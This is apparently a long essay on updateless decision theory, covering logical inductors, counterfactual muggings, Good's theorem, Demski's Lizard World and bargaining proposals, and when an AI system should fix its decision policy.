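An agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself will do this anyway, because while it is weak it chooses the program it will run when it is strong. The strong agent is updateless about whatever the weak one couldn't compute. It is also the weak agent's successor, or "Son of X", where X is the weak agent's decision theory. On this account, an updateless agent and a "Son of X" are the same thing, and there is a different one for each X. If X is causal decision theory, for example, the successor will ignore forecasts that the rewrite could not affect.

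A late adopter already has her computing power. She can imitate the construction by writing a weak program now and following its output, but she writes it knowing that the digit is even. If she would rather keep her $100, she can give the program just enough power to calculate the digit.

### Logical inductors and policy selection

To apply the construction, you need to know what a weak agent should believe about calculations it hasn't done. A *logical inductor* produces such beliefs by running an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the inductor's probability that it is. The traders are programs with limited running time, and the inductor sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

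If the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, a simple trader could get rich by selling the shares, because only about one in ten pays out. The price for distant digits therefore settles at around 10 cents, then moves to nearly $1 or nearly $0 once the inductor has run long enough to work out the digit.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski uses two stages of one inductor. Write P_n for its prices at stage n, with later stages doing more computation, and let f(n) be a stage well before n. The agent uses the early prices P_f(n) to choose a policy π, which is a program that takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an act:

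π\* = argmax_π E_f(n)[utility | the agent follows π], and then act = π\*(P_n).

The agent pays Omega if the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). It still uses everything it has learned by stage n, but only in the way chosen at that earlier stage.

The same method helps in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor fills the opaque box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. An agent that uses all its power can calculate what the predictor will do, so it treats the contents of the box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent at stage f(n) cannot yet work out the prediction, but the predictor can work out what the agent will choose at that stage, the agent does best to choose a policy of taking only the opaque box,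 and the predictor fills that box.

An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so a late adopter that kept the program could, unlike a person, run it again from the beginning and recover exactly what it would have believed at any earlier stage. It would not have to guess at its old beliefs, as Meacham's agent does, but it would still have to decide which stage to go back to.

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" and says it seems to fail on at least one problem. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, which the agent occasionally does to learn. Crossing for any other reason is safe. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would indeed blow up. A result in logic called Löb's theorem lets the agent turn this reasoning into a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, so it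 stays off the bridge except when experimenting. Choosing an earlier stage only delays this, because f(n) keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof by that stage. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, but he was fairly sure of it.

### How much the first stage should compute

The theory does not fix the value of the function f. With the same stakes as before, paying is worth 1,000 − 1,100p dollars, where p is now the early stage's probability that the digit is even. The made-up probabilities below show how the agent's policy could change with the stage.

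| Stage that chooses the policy | Probability that the digit is even | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very early, with erratic prices | 0.97 | −$67 | Refuse |
| Later, with distant digits priced sensibly | 0.5 | $450 | Pay |
| Later still, with this digit computed | 0.999 | −$98.90 | Refuse |

By the stage in the last row, the inductor has already learned what the agent wanted to be updateless about. The stage in the first row is too early for the inductor to have formed sensible beliefs. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, and Demski concludes that an agent bound by them would make basically arbitrary choices.

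An early stage can also make the agent pay when it shouldn't. Suppose Omega asks whether 7 × 8 is even, and the agent uses a stage so primitive that it assigns "odd" a probability of 30%. Paying is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 100 = $230 by that estimate, so the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a world in which 7 × 8 is odd. Demski accepts this as a real trade-off, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously in order to pay in muggings on easier calculations.

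He wants a principled way to choose f but doubts that there is one. *Predictable Exploration* recommends making decisions at the earliest stage where they can sensibly be made, but notes that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

Richard Ngo asked in a comment on Demski's post whether an even earlier stage could choose how to use stage f(n). Soto replied that he and Demski had tried adding such stages. Each one further protects the agent from learning the wrong thing too soon, but it also gives the first choice to a stage that knows less and is more likely to choose something silly. The agent still has to decide how fast f should grow.

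Dai, who had proposed a similar two-stage theory called UDT2 in 2011, saw a further problem when several developers are building AI systems. A system whose first stage is shorter can commit sooner, so each developer has a reason to make that stage shorter than would otherwise be best. This creates a commitment race, and the winning system is bound by a policy it chose with very poor beliefs. Dai said he would like to avoid this but didn't know how.

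### Supposing that a false statement is true

When the digit of pi is odd, Omega has to work out what you would have done if it had been even. There is no possible world in which that digit is even, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails.

Nesov uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, to explain how Omega might predict what you would do if the digit were even. Suppose your program computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. Running the program unchanged would only show Omega that you pay when the digit is odd. So Omega finds the part that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "no", and runs the rest. The altered program doesn't pay, so you don't get the prize.

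Commenters objected that Omega's answer depends on which computations it treats as unknown. One asked how Omega would handle a mugging based on whether 0 is even. He or she concluded that what you would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were, has no objective answer and depends on how someone programmed Omega. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thinks the problem arises only if you check the digit yourself. If you take Omega's word, Omega can ask what you would do on hearing that the digit was even, which is a question about an ordinary observation. But if you always check, you would have found that the digit was odd.

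Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization in Berkeley, ran into the same difficulty. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to give every theory of arithmetic a "quality" between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen consistency test. A statement has the quality of the best theory containing it. This allows false statements to differ in quality, but the participants got stuck trying to say what an agent would do if a digit were different.

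*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that some agents have no good answer to the question of which computations to treat as unknown. It considers a mugging with a $2 prize and a $1 demand, decided by a distant binary digit that the agent already knows. If the digit is the winning one, the agent adopts a policy of paying, since it will never have to pay. If the digit is the losing one, it adopts a policy of refusing. If Omega rewards the policy the agent has adopted, the agent gets $2 half the time and never pays, for an average of $1, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

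For an advanced inductor, it is hard to make sense of the objection that if the digit had been different, the agent would have computed a different digit and adopted a different policy. Some of the inductor's traders compute the digit by well-known methods, others use encrypted calculations or random sampling, and others check their own work and report an error if someone has altered it. To make them all agree on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify one related fact after another until it had changed all of mathematics.

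If Omega instead alters only the calculations it can find, two inductors with the same beliefs and behaviour could get different results. If most of the traders in one inductor work in ways Omega can't detect, that inductor goes on believing the true digit, and Omega predicts that it will pay. In the other, the traders accept the false digit, Omega predicts a refusal, and the agent gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the mugging is unfair because it rewards agents for how they think rather than what they do. On this view, the agent's task is to influence the computation that the predictor runs, and it doesn't need to care about impossible worlds.

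The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, a relative of timeless and updateless decision theory, has an agent suppose that her decision procedure returns some act, even if that is mathematically impossible. Schwarz asks why she shouldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses that act, which is an ordinary possibility. This could spare her from supposing falsehoods about her own choice, but it wouldn't help Omega, because there is no kind of agent for whom the 10,001st digit of pi is even.

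Some cases of this sort don't require supposing something impossible. In a game from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but the predictor doesn't, and thinks the two equally likely. The predictor can therefore consider both values without imagining that mathematics is different. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would take the $5 if the bit were 0. A policy of taking $5 on 0 and $10 on 1 is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 110 = $57.50, whereas always taking the $10 is worth $10. An agent that acts on everything it has computed takes the $10 whichever value the bit has, so it never gets the reward.

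### Following what the predictor holds fixed

If Omega's method determines what counts as a different digit, it may also determine which results the agent can safely use. Demski illustrates this with a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. It asks for $10 if the real toss lands heads, and gives the agent $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads.

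Suppose you see ten heads in a row, so your probability of another is 11/12. If Omega considers only what you would have done after those ten heads, you should refuse to pay, because paying is worthwhile only if that probability is below 10/11. If Omega instead makes your chance of the prize equal to your overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you could have seen, you should pay after any sequence, as though you knew the coin was fair. An updateless agent therefore uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them as given.

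An agent can profit from using such information. In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent may look at a clue before a mugging with the $2 prize and the $1 demand, and the clue matches the decisive bit 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the clue and always pays averages 50 cents. One that pays only when the clue is favourable averages ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 62.5 cents, as long as Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines the other outcome. So the agent should learn everything that will stay the same in the predictor's imagined case before it chooses a policy.

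A late adopter facing a counterfactual mugging on the 10,000th digit of pi needs to set aside only the digit and whatever she has inferred from it, because Omega will hold nearly all of arithmetic fixed when it considers a different digit. But she has to know how her predictor reasons, and a rival in a negotiation is unlikely to tell her.

Demski would like an agent's uncertainty about computations to work in the same way, so that the agent acts on what it has computed unless it sees a good reason not to. This might keep an inductor's terrible early beliefs from doing much harm. However, nobody has a satisfactory definition of what such an agent observes. Thinking for longer changes many of its beliefs at once, so Demski treats its entire state of belief as the observation. But a statement listing all the inductor's present prices is far longer than any statement it has yet priced, so the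 agent has no probabilities for its own possible observations. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that assigns them. Demski conjectures that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a workable theory, but he hasn't proved it.

### Physics and logic

Kosoy thinks an agent should keep to its prior about the physical world but learn freely about mathematics. Some physical actions are irreversible and might ruin the agent, so it can't safely try everything and has to rely on its prior. But it can try any computation it has the resources for, provided that it can ignore the side effects.

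Her agents would therefore pay in the original mugging, and in a long series of muggings if Omega used a new digit of pi each time, but they would not keep paying if Omega reused the same digit.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed much the same rule because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking. He admitted that an agent following it would lose money in muggings that depend on digits of pi, but he expected these to be rare. If they were common, the agent could make a binding commitment before calculating the digits.

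Soto replied to him that, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths about the world, and it isn't obvious that every agent would put the boundary in the same place. Reading the 10,000th digit of pi off a calculator, for instance, is a physical observation, but it also tells you the result of a computation. Soto grants that this may not matter much in practice. His second reply, which worries him more, is that rivals who don't follow the rule might settle their policies first and so exploit an agent that does follow it. A binding commitment would not fully solve this, because the agent would have to choose it before thinking much about anything.

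The commenter wasn't persuaded. He asked for a realistic negotiation in which being updateless about logic helps, since in the examples he had seen it seemed to lead to terrible decisions. Soto has a point about exploitation, but the case for accepting the loss looks stronger for a late adopter, because she has already done most of the thinking she would have to disregard under a stricter rule, and her rivals may well have taken that into account.

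The mathematics behind Kosoy's proposal is still developing. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover computations and physical states together, and give a method for determining which computations the physical universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains the theory's view that a thing exists if the right computation is running anywhere in the universe.

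The broader infra-Bayesian approach also has a first working program, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Its agent keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses and chooses the act with the best worst-case expected value. The agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where agents using classical decision theory do worse. But the program handles only simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. Newcomb's problem also doesn't require an agent to disregard a calculation it has finished, so the result doesn't settle whether the line between physics and logic is the right one.

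### What to update on

Soto and Demski tried to build an updateless agent out of logical inductors, but they could not derive from the theory which information it should update on. Learning a digit of pi helps an agent in some situations and makes it lose the prize in others, and the same is true of every other fact it might compute. There are endless partly updateless theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, each treating different facts as known.

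Soto explains why an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which parts to use. If what the agent has learned affects how it decides, it has already updated on that information. Otherwise, it is following an updateless policy.

You could avoid the conflict if you knew in advance where each fact would matter. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi will be useful to you only if a quiz-show host asks for it. You could plan to compute it on the show and forget it afterwards, and you still wouldn't know it if Omega turned up. But people rarely know in advance what a piece of mathematics will be useful for.

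In 2025, Demski wrote that the version of updateless decision theory he and Soto had produced was "not a very good one". It also hadn't led to a proof that an agent using the theory would want to stay as it is.

Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, starts from the fact that agents have no plan for most of what they learn. He distinguishes observations for which you could have written a row in your table from those for which you couldn't or didn't. According to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, the agent chooses an act by adding up several kinds of effect, including its causal consequences and its effects on worlds where things went differently. It defers to the beliefs of its earlier versions about these effects, with a correction for cases in which an earlier version expected the later one to undervalue early commitments. If the agent thinks that predictors and muggings are rare, causal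 consequences will usually determine its choice, and it will act much as an updateful agent would. Everything a late adopter computed before the change is an unplanned observation, and the earlier self she would defer to had never considered being updateless.

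## What an agent gains by learning first

When learning has cost an agent money, someone was forecasting her behaviour or responding to it. Most decisions aren't like that, and in those an agent usually does better to find out what she can before she acts. If she stops revising her beliefs too early, she may keep mistakes that a little more experience would have corrected.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never lowers it by making a free observation before she chooses. An observation is free if she gives up nothing to make it, including time and other opportunities.

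Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money $1 bet on a racehorse. Say you give the horse a 40% chance of winning. You decline the bet, because it would lose you 20 cents on average. A tipster then offers you a free forecast. You think he is as likely to forecast a win as a loss, and you would put the horse's chance at 70% if he forecast a win and at 10% if he forecast a loss. If you listen, you will bet half the time and gain an average of 40 cents when you do, so the tip is worth 20 cents. At worst, the tipster knows nothing, in which case your estimate stays at 40% whatever he says and his tip is worth nothing.

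The general proof is short. Let P(e) be the probability of observing e, and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a given e. Choosing at once is worth

max_a Σ_e P(e) · EU(a | e),

and looking before choosing is worth

Σ_e P(e) · max_a EU(a | e).

An agent who looks before acting can pick the best act for each observation instead of having to pick a single act for all of them. In the same way, a government that could choose the best tax system for each state would do at least as well as one that had to choose the same system for the whole country.

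The philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent is certain that she will revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. A prisoner has no reason to want the experiment if he expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) gives a more ordinary example from his own grading. He prefers not to know students' names when he grades their papers, because he might give too much weight to how well a student did last time.

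The agent must also learn from the observation exactly which of several mutually exclusive things is true. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, which you can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the position is even, and you are wrong. If the position is even, you become two-thirds confident that it is odd, and you are wrong again. Someone who sells bets on "odd" and "even" for 60 cents each, with a $1 payout, can therefore expect you to buy the losing bet whenever you look, whereas you would buy neither without looking.

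### How predictors break the proof

Good also assumed that making the observation doesn't affect anything that the success of an act depends on. In a variant of Newcomb's problem from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how she will respond to this offer. An evidential decision theorist who looked would take both boxes whatever she saw. A perfect predictor would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so she would get $1,000. If she refuses to look, she takes one box and gets $1 million. She should therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free.

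Predictors can make the formulas fail in two places. In Parfit's hitchhiker, keeping the $1,000 is the better act once you observe that you are in town, but being someone who would keep it makes you less likely to observe that, so P(e) is no longer a fixed weight. In counterfactual mugging, your policy doesn't affect how the coin lands, but what you receive after winning depends on what you would have done after losing, so EU(a | e) depends on more than the act you choose after e.

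If neither of these things happens, a late adopter loses nothing by updating, as with the balls in the urn, and gains whatever the observations were worth.

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality, under which a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. For example, you might program a computer to bet on heads if it rains tomorrow and on tails if it doesn't, without ever finding out whether it rained. You could still bet the same way in both cases, so having the computer can't make your best option worse.

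An updateless agent chooses among her tables this way. She can add a row for a new observation and enter the same act as before if that is best.

### The trade-off between using information and keeping its advantages

The agent still has to decide which rows should differ. Martín Soto describes this as a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not letting one's acts depend on what one learns. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he says that an updateless agent has already used her prior to judge whether letting her future acts depend on future information would be worthwhile, and has decided against it for almost all acts.

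An agent can rarely foresee every situation in which a fact will matter, so she needs a general rule for whether to use it. Suppose using a fact would gain her $60 in an ordinary decision, but being someone who uses it would cost her $450 if a predictor made her an offer that depended on whether she is. If one in ten situations involves such a predictor, using the fact gains her 0.9 × $60 = $54 and costs her 0.1 × $450 = $45 on average, so she should use it. If more than 60/510 of the situations, or about 12%, involve such a predictor, she should ignore it.

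Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help, because what the agent has learned either affects that decision or adds nothing to it. For example, someone who has learned that she lost Omega's toss will find reasons to include the toss among the facts she uses. Soto made the same argument about computations.

The same problem arises with the 12%. Before adopting a rule, she could investigate how common predictors are. A rival might then arrange for her to see evidence that predictors are rare, and deal with her once she has decided to act on everything she knows. Soto thinks an agent may still find useful patterns, such as a whole area of mathematics that is usually safe to learn about, but he doesn't expect any simple rule to separate the safe facts from the harmful ones.

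### Paying every week for the same coin

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) argues for learning with an example. Omega tosses a coin once, you lose, and you pay $100. A week later it asks for another $100 over the same toss, and it intends to return every week forever. Had you won, it would have given you $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that you would pay after losing.

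Each week's payment is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950 by the prior, whether it is the first or the five-hundredth, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski assumes that you can afford the payments and that a dollar is always worth the same to you, except that later dollars count for slightly less, which keeps the total finite. If each week's delay reduces a dollar's value by 0.1%, paying for ever is worth $4.95 million by the prior, and the version of you that lost pays a discounted total of $100,000.

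Demski suspects that many readers who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have paid $10,000 to benefit a world that never existed. He asks anyone still comfortable with paying to imagine replacing the coin with a binary digit of pi.

The repetition may not add much to the original case. One commenter compared it to a mugging in which Omega shows up once and asks for a recurring payment, and Dai saw nothing wrong with continuing to pay. Demski later agreed that the example persuades mainly people who already share his view. But it does isolate what Demski objects to, a prior that no amount of experience can override.

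### Lizard World

Demski thinks his other example is more convincing. When people say that an updateless agent pays Omega, they assume her prior matches the description of the problem. A real agent would have started with a much broader prior and learned from experience that she was facing Omega. One standard proposal, the Solomonoff prior, spreads probability over all computable worlds and gives more to those with shorter descriptions. An agent needs a prior about that broad to learn what kind of world she lives in, but a prior that broad includes many very strange worlds.

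In one such world, Lizard World, lizards admire updateful behaviour and reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would, including on Earth. They make an exception for behaviour aimed at earning their reward, which an updateful agent would not pursue. Suppose an agent's prior gives Earth and Lizard World a probability of one half each. The policy of paying Omega is worth $450 on Earth, and the policy of refusing earns R dollars in Lizard World. Since the two worlds are equally likely, she refuses if R is more than 450.

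She refuses even though she can see that she is on Earth and that there are no lizards. If λ is her prior probability for Lizard World, she refuses whenever λR exceeds 450(1 − λ).

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which she refuses Omega on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $450 |
| 10% | $4,050 |
| 1% | $44,550 |
| 0.1% | $449,550 |

Giving the lizards a low probability is therefore not enough if the prior also allows them to be very generous. The problem also isn't limited to lizards who care about Omega. Others might reward people for never eating apples on Earth, and an agent whose prior included them would go without apples all her life.

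A commenter objected that these worlds may cancel out, since for every lizard who rewards a policy there could be another who punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated his case. He still expects that, under a broad prior not designed with this problem in mind, imaginary worlds will in many situations influence the agent more than what she knows about her own world. For example, if she assigns a 1% probability to lizards who pay her $1 million for obeying and 0.9% to lizards who take $1 million from her for it, obeying still has an expected gain of $1,000.

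### Two conditions on learning

Demski proposes two conditions that would prevent this. Let P0 be the agent's original prior, and let P1, P2 and so on be what that prior would become if she updated it on each thing she actually learns.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time after which all her decisions maximize expected utility according to P_n. Because this condition covers P0, she must eventually act as an ordinary updateless agent would. But she must also eventually act as though she had updated on any given fact, so the same acts must eventually maximize expected utility under P0 and each later prior.

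An agent satisfies *Eventual Learning* if, at each time t, she follows the updateless policy that is best according to her old beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. The beliefs she acts on therefore eventually include every fact she learns.

Learning-UDT keeps the updateless plan but narrows the prior. In the weekly mugging, the best policy under P0 is to always pay, while the best policy under P1, which includes the result of the toss, is to always refuse. No agent can do both, so an agent who met the condition could not be in that situation. Her prior would have to limit how long, or how much, her actions in one possible world can matter in another.

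Eventual Learning allows any prior, but the agent eventually abandons her original plan. Suppose P_n is what she believes after n weeks, and every 100 weeks she switches to acting on the next P_n. She pays Omega for 99 weeks while acting on P0. In the hundredth week she starts acting on P1, which includes her loss, and she stops paying. Ignoring the discount for delay, the part of the plan she carried out was worth 99 × $4,950 = $490,050 by her original prior, and by that same prior she gives up $4,950 for every week after she stops.

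The same agent still pays if Omega tosses a new coin each week, because the beliefs she acts on are always older than the latest toss. Eventual Learning can even make her more willing to pay. If she learned in her first week that she was on Earth, the lizards no longer keep her from paying from the hundredth week onwards.

The result therefore depends on how fast f grows. An agent with f(t) = t is fully updateful and satisfies Eventual Learning. Demski intends f to grow much more slowly, so that an agent who faces one new coin after another learns to pay. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open whether a broad prior could satisfy Learning-UDT and still lead the agent to pay in ordinary muggings.

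Demski imagines an opponent who objects that limiting the prior means advising people to be deluded, unless the connections between possible worlds are also limited in reality. He concedes, for now, that they may not be. He compares the restriction to researchers' assumption that no single mistake is fatal to an agent that learns by trial and error. Nobody believes this about the actual world, but without the assumption such an agent can't safely explore. He also suspects that an agent with finite computing power can believe in only so many connections at once, in which case some limit might exist without anyone imposing it.

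### Hypotheses that bargain over the policy

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent's hypotheses could bargain over her policy. The bargain would then determine the weight each hypothesis gets, and even a fair coin might not count as 50–50. In Demski's toy example, Omega asks for $100 up to five times over the same coin toss. You start with $500 whichever way the coin lands, and if you win the toss, Omega pays $10,000 per agreement. The chosen policy maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two cases, which is the Nash bargaining solution if failure to agree would leave both hypotheses with nothing.

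| Times you pay after losing | Wealth if you won | Wealth if you lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

So you pay twice and then stop, whereas an agent who averaged the two cases would pay all five times. The result depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. If each party could have fallen back on refusing Omega and keeping the $500, the version of you that lost would never have agreed to pay anything.

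Demski called this sketch hand-wavy, and in 2025 he followed it with a definite proposal, *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides her prior into hypotheses. The fallback for each hypothesis is the utility she would expect under it if she acted updatefully. She then chooses the policy that maximizes the product, across hypotheses, of the gains over these fallbacks.

The proposal helps with the earlier example of the AI that averaged the rainbow and puppy hypotheses and so produced rainbows everywhere. That policy would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, which is worse than the fallback. There is therefore no bargain, and the AI acts on what it learns.

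In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski says that if an even mixture of rainbows and puppies really is the best description of our preferences, the AI should maximize rainbows. His proposal is for cases where the mixture instead describes our uncertainty about values we have but can't yet articulate. He believes the proposal applies equally to uncertainty about the right prior.

Whether such an agent would pay Omega depends on how she divides her prior into hypotheses. If winning and losing the toss are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the losing hypothesis $100 below its fallback, so she refuses. If a single hypothesis contains the fair coin and both its outcomes, paying gains that hypothesis an average of $450, so she pays. She still needs to know which uncertainties to average over and which to bargain over.

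Lizard World is also still a problem. The lizards reward updateful behaviour, so the updateful fallback already gives them what they want. Any policy of paying Omega would leave their hypothesis worse off, so they can veto it. Bargaining does protect her from the lizards who want her to give up apples, because the Earth hypothesis would veto this unless it got something in return. Demski had hoped to justify ignoring hypotheses as greedy when they demand influence over too many other worlds. The lizards' veto suggests that bargaining from an updateful fallback won't always achieve this.

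### Whether the problem is only a bad prior

Dai replied to Demski that a bad prior can ruin any Bayesian agent. An updateful agent might start with a strong belief in a god who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and she too would go without apples all her life. Dai asked why, if a more reasonable prior is the remedy for her, it wouldn't also work for an updateless agent.

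Demski agrees that both have a problem but thinks the updateless agent's is much worse. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when it predicts her experience badly. If she starts with a 10% belief in the god, and her experience is 20 times as likely if there is no such god, her belief falls to about 0.6%. An updateless agent who gave Lizard World 10% would still give it a weight of 10% in choosing her policy after seeing evidence that was 20 times as likely on Earth. Training can also correct an updateful agent's estimates of what her acts are worth, but it doesn't reduce the weight of Lizard World in an updateless agent's prior.

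Both would be satisfied with a prior that gave the lizards almost no weight, but they disagree about how to find one. If agents find such a prior partly by learning, as Demski expects, a late adopter has an advantage because her experience has already ruled out many hypotheses that a newly created updateless agent would have to take seriously.

### Whether an agent that updates would change itself again

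Demski's imaginary opponent also objects that an agent who obeyed Eventual Learning would, like any agent that updates, have an incentive to bind herself, and so would want to stop obeying it. The opponent adds that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in her present circumstances only when her prior gives her a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior isn't always a good reason. In 2024 he could also say that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as she is.

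Proofs under restrictive assumptions have since appeared. In 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport showed that an agent using UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying herself, provided that the world is "fair", meaning that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The three find the theorem unsatisfying, because an agent who chooses her whole policy at once never has to trust a later self whose decisions she can't predict.

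Before that proof appeared, a commenter on Demski's essay had questioned this kind of assumption by extending Finnveden's argument about successors. A person's decision about how to program an AI may be correlated mainly with the decisions of other people, while the corresponding decision by a vastly more capable descendant of that AI, a thousand years later, may be correlated mainly with those of other advanced AIs. The person could then want the descendant to act on different correlations from the ones it would choose. Demski accepted that the assumption was a big one but thought a theorem of this kind would need it.

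Even if the assumption holds, the theorem uses the agent's own prior to evaluate every policy. It applies to an agent with absurd beliefs as well as to one with sensible beliefs, so an agent's satisfaction with herself is no evidence that her prior is good.

The opponent replies that an agent must trust her own prior, because it is the best description of the world she can give. Demski points out that it is the best only among the descriptions she can write down in full. You can think that a better-informed friend has more accurate beliefs than yours without knowing what they are, and you can think the same of yourself in ten years' time. Ideally, you would list everything your later self might come to believe and plan for each case now. If your later self will know far more than you do, the list will be too long to hold in mind, and it may be more sensible to let her decide.

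### What waiting costs and what it saves

An agent who puts off becoming updateless will learn some facts that predictors' later offers depend on, and she will lose the chance to coordinate with the versions of herself that learned something else. In return, she won't have committed herself to the errors of a prior she held when she knew less.

Suppose she expects to learn, while she waits, the results of ten tosses that predictors will ask her about. Being updateless about each would have been worth $450, so waiting forfeits $4,500. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that her present prior contains a mistake that would cost her $30,000 over her lifetime, which is an expected loss of $6,000. Waiting is better if it would remove more than three quarters of that loss. If she expected only two tosses, it would have to remove more than 15%.

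To replace these figures with real ones, she would need to know how often others will act on forecasts of her behaviour, how accurate the forecasts will be, and how many of the facts she is about to learn will matter to them. She would also need to know how bad her prior is and how quickly experience would improve it.

An average may not be the right way to combine the figures either. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who maximizes her expected wealth. If she is repeatedly offered even odds on an event with a 60% chance, she should stake everything each time. After ten bets, there is a 99.4% chance that she has lost it all. A gambler who stakes only a fraction of her money each time will usually outlast her. Updateful agents might likewise outlast updateless ones, because they don't stake everything on one prior. But Soto also thinks they might lose most of their resources to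 rivals who exploit them, and he doesn't know which effect would be larger.

Another difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use when comparing the gains and losses. By the agent's original prior, learning before she settles her policy can never be an advantage, since "update and then do what looks best" is one of the policies she could have chosen at the start. Forfeited value uses that prior, so it counts all the lost coordination and none of the errors avoided. If she instead uses her beliefs after losing a toss, she counts the errors she has avoided, but the lost coordination appears to have saved her $100. To weigh the avoided errors against the lost coordination, she needs a prior that has been corrected for her early mistakes but doesn't yet include the result of the toss.

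## When an AI system should settle its policy

Anyone building an AI system has to make this comparison without such a prior. A language model has been trained on much of what people have written before anybody asks how it makes decisions, so it can adopt updateless decision-making only after learning from that text. Its developers can still influence what it learns afterwards and which commitments it makes. How soon they should act depends on what the system would lose by learning more. One possible loss, which could be very large, involves agents the system will never meet.

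### Cooperation with distant agents

Under *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), an agent promotes the aims of distant agents who reason as it does, because doing so is evidence that they will promote its aims too. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* combines the case for cooperating with a near-copy in a prisoner's dilemma with an idea from modern physics, that we probably live in a universe or multiverse large enough to contain many other civilizations, some of whose members decide much as we do. You can't send them anything, but you can use some of your resources in ways they would value and take this as evidence that they are doing the same for you.

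Suppose there are a million such agents, half with aims A and half with aims B. Each can spend its resources on its own aims, which is worth 10 by its own aims and 0 by the other aims, or on a compromise, which is worth 8 by both. If every agent compromises, the total value is 8 million by each set of aims, instead of 5 million.

Suppose an agent has aims A, and its decision to compromise raises the probability that any given other agent compromises by one in 100,000. By compromising, it gives up 2 of its own and expects to lose another 10 through the agents who share its aims, but it expects to gain 40 through those who don't, so it comes out 28 ahead. A causal decision theorist would count only the loss of 2.

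Nguyen and Aldred point out in their 2024 FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, that the influence on each agent is tiny but there are many agents. They also cite an argument by William MacAskill and colleagues for acting on the combined influence even if you doubt evidential decision theory (EDT). With 10% credence in EDT and 90% in causal decision theory (CDT), compromising in the example is worth 0.1 × 28 − 0.9 × 2 = 1. Nguyen and Aldred would be uncomfortable relying on this argument if CDT were almost certainly right, but they don't think anyone should be that confident in it.

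The example assumes that the agent's choice is equally good evidence about both groups. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values. If the influence on the agents with aims A were five times as large, the expected loss through them would rise from 10 to 50, and compromising would leave the agent 12 worse off.

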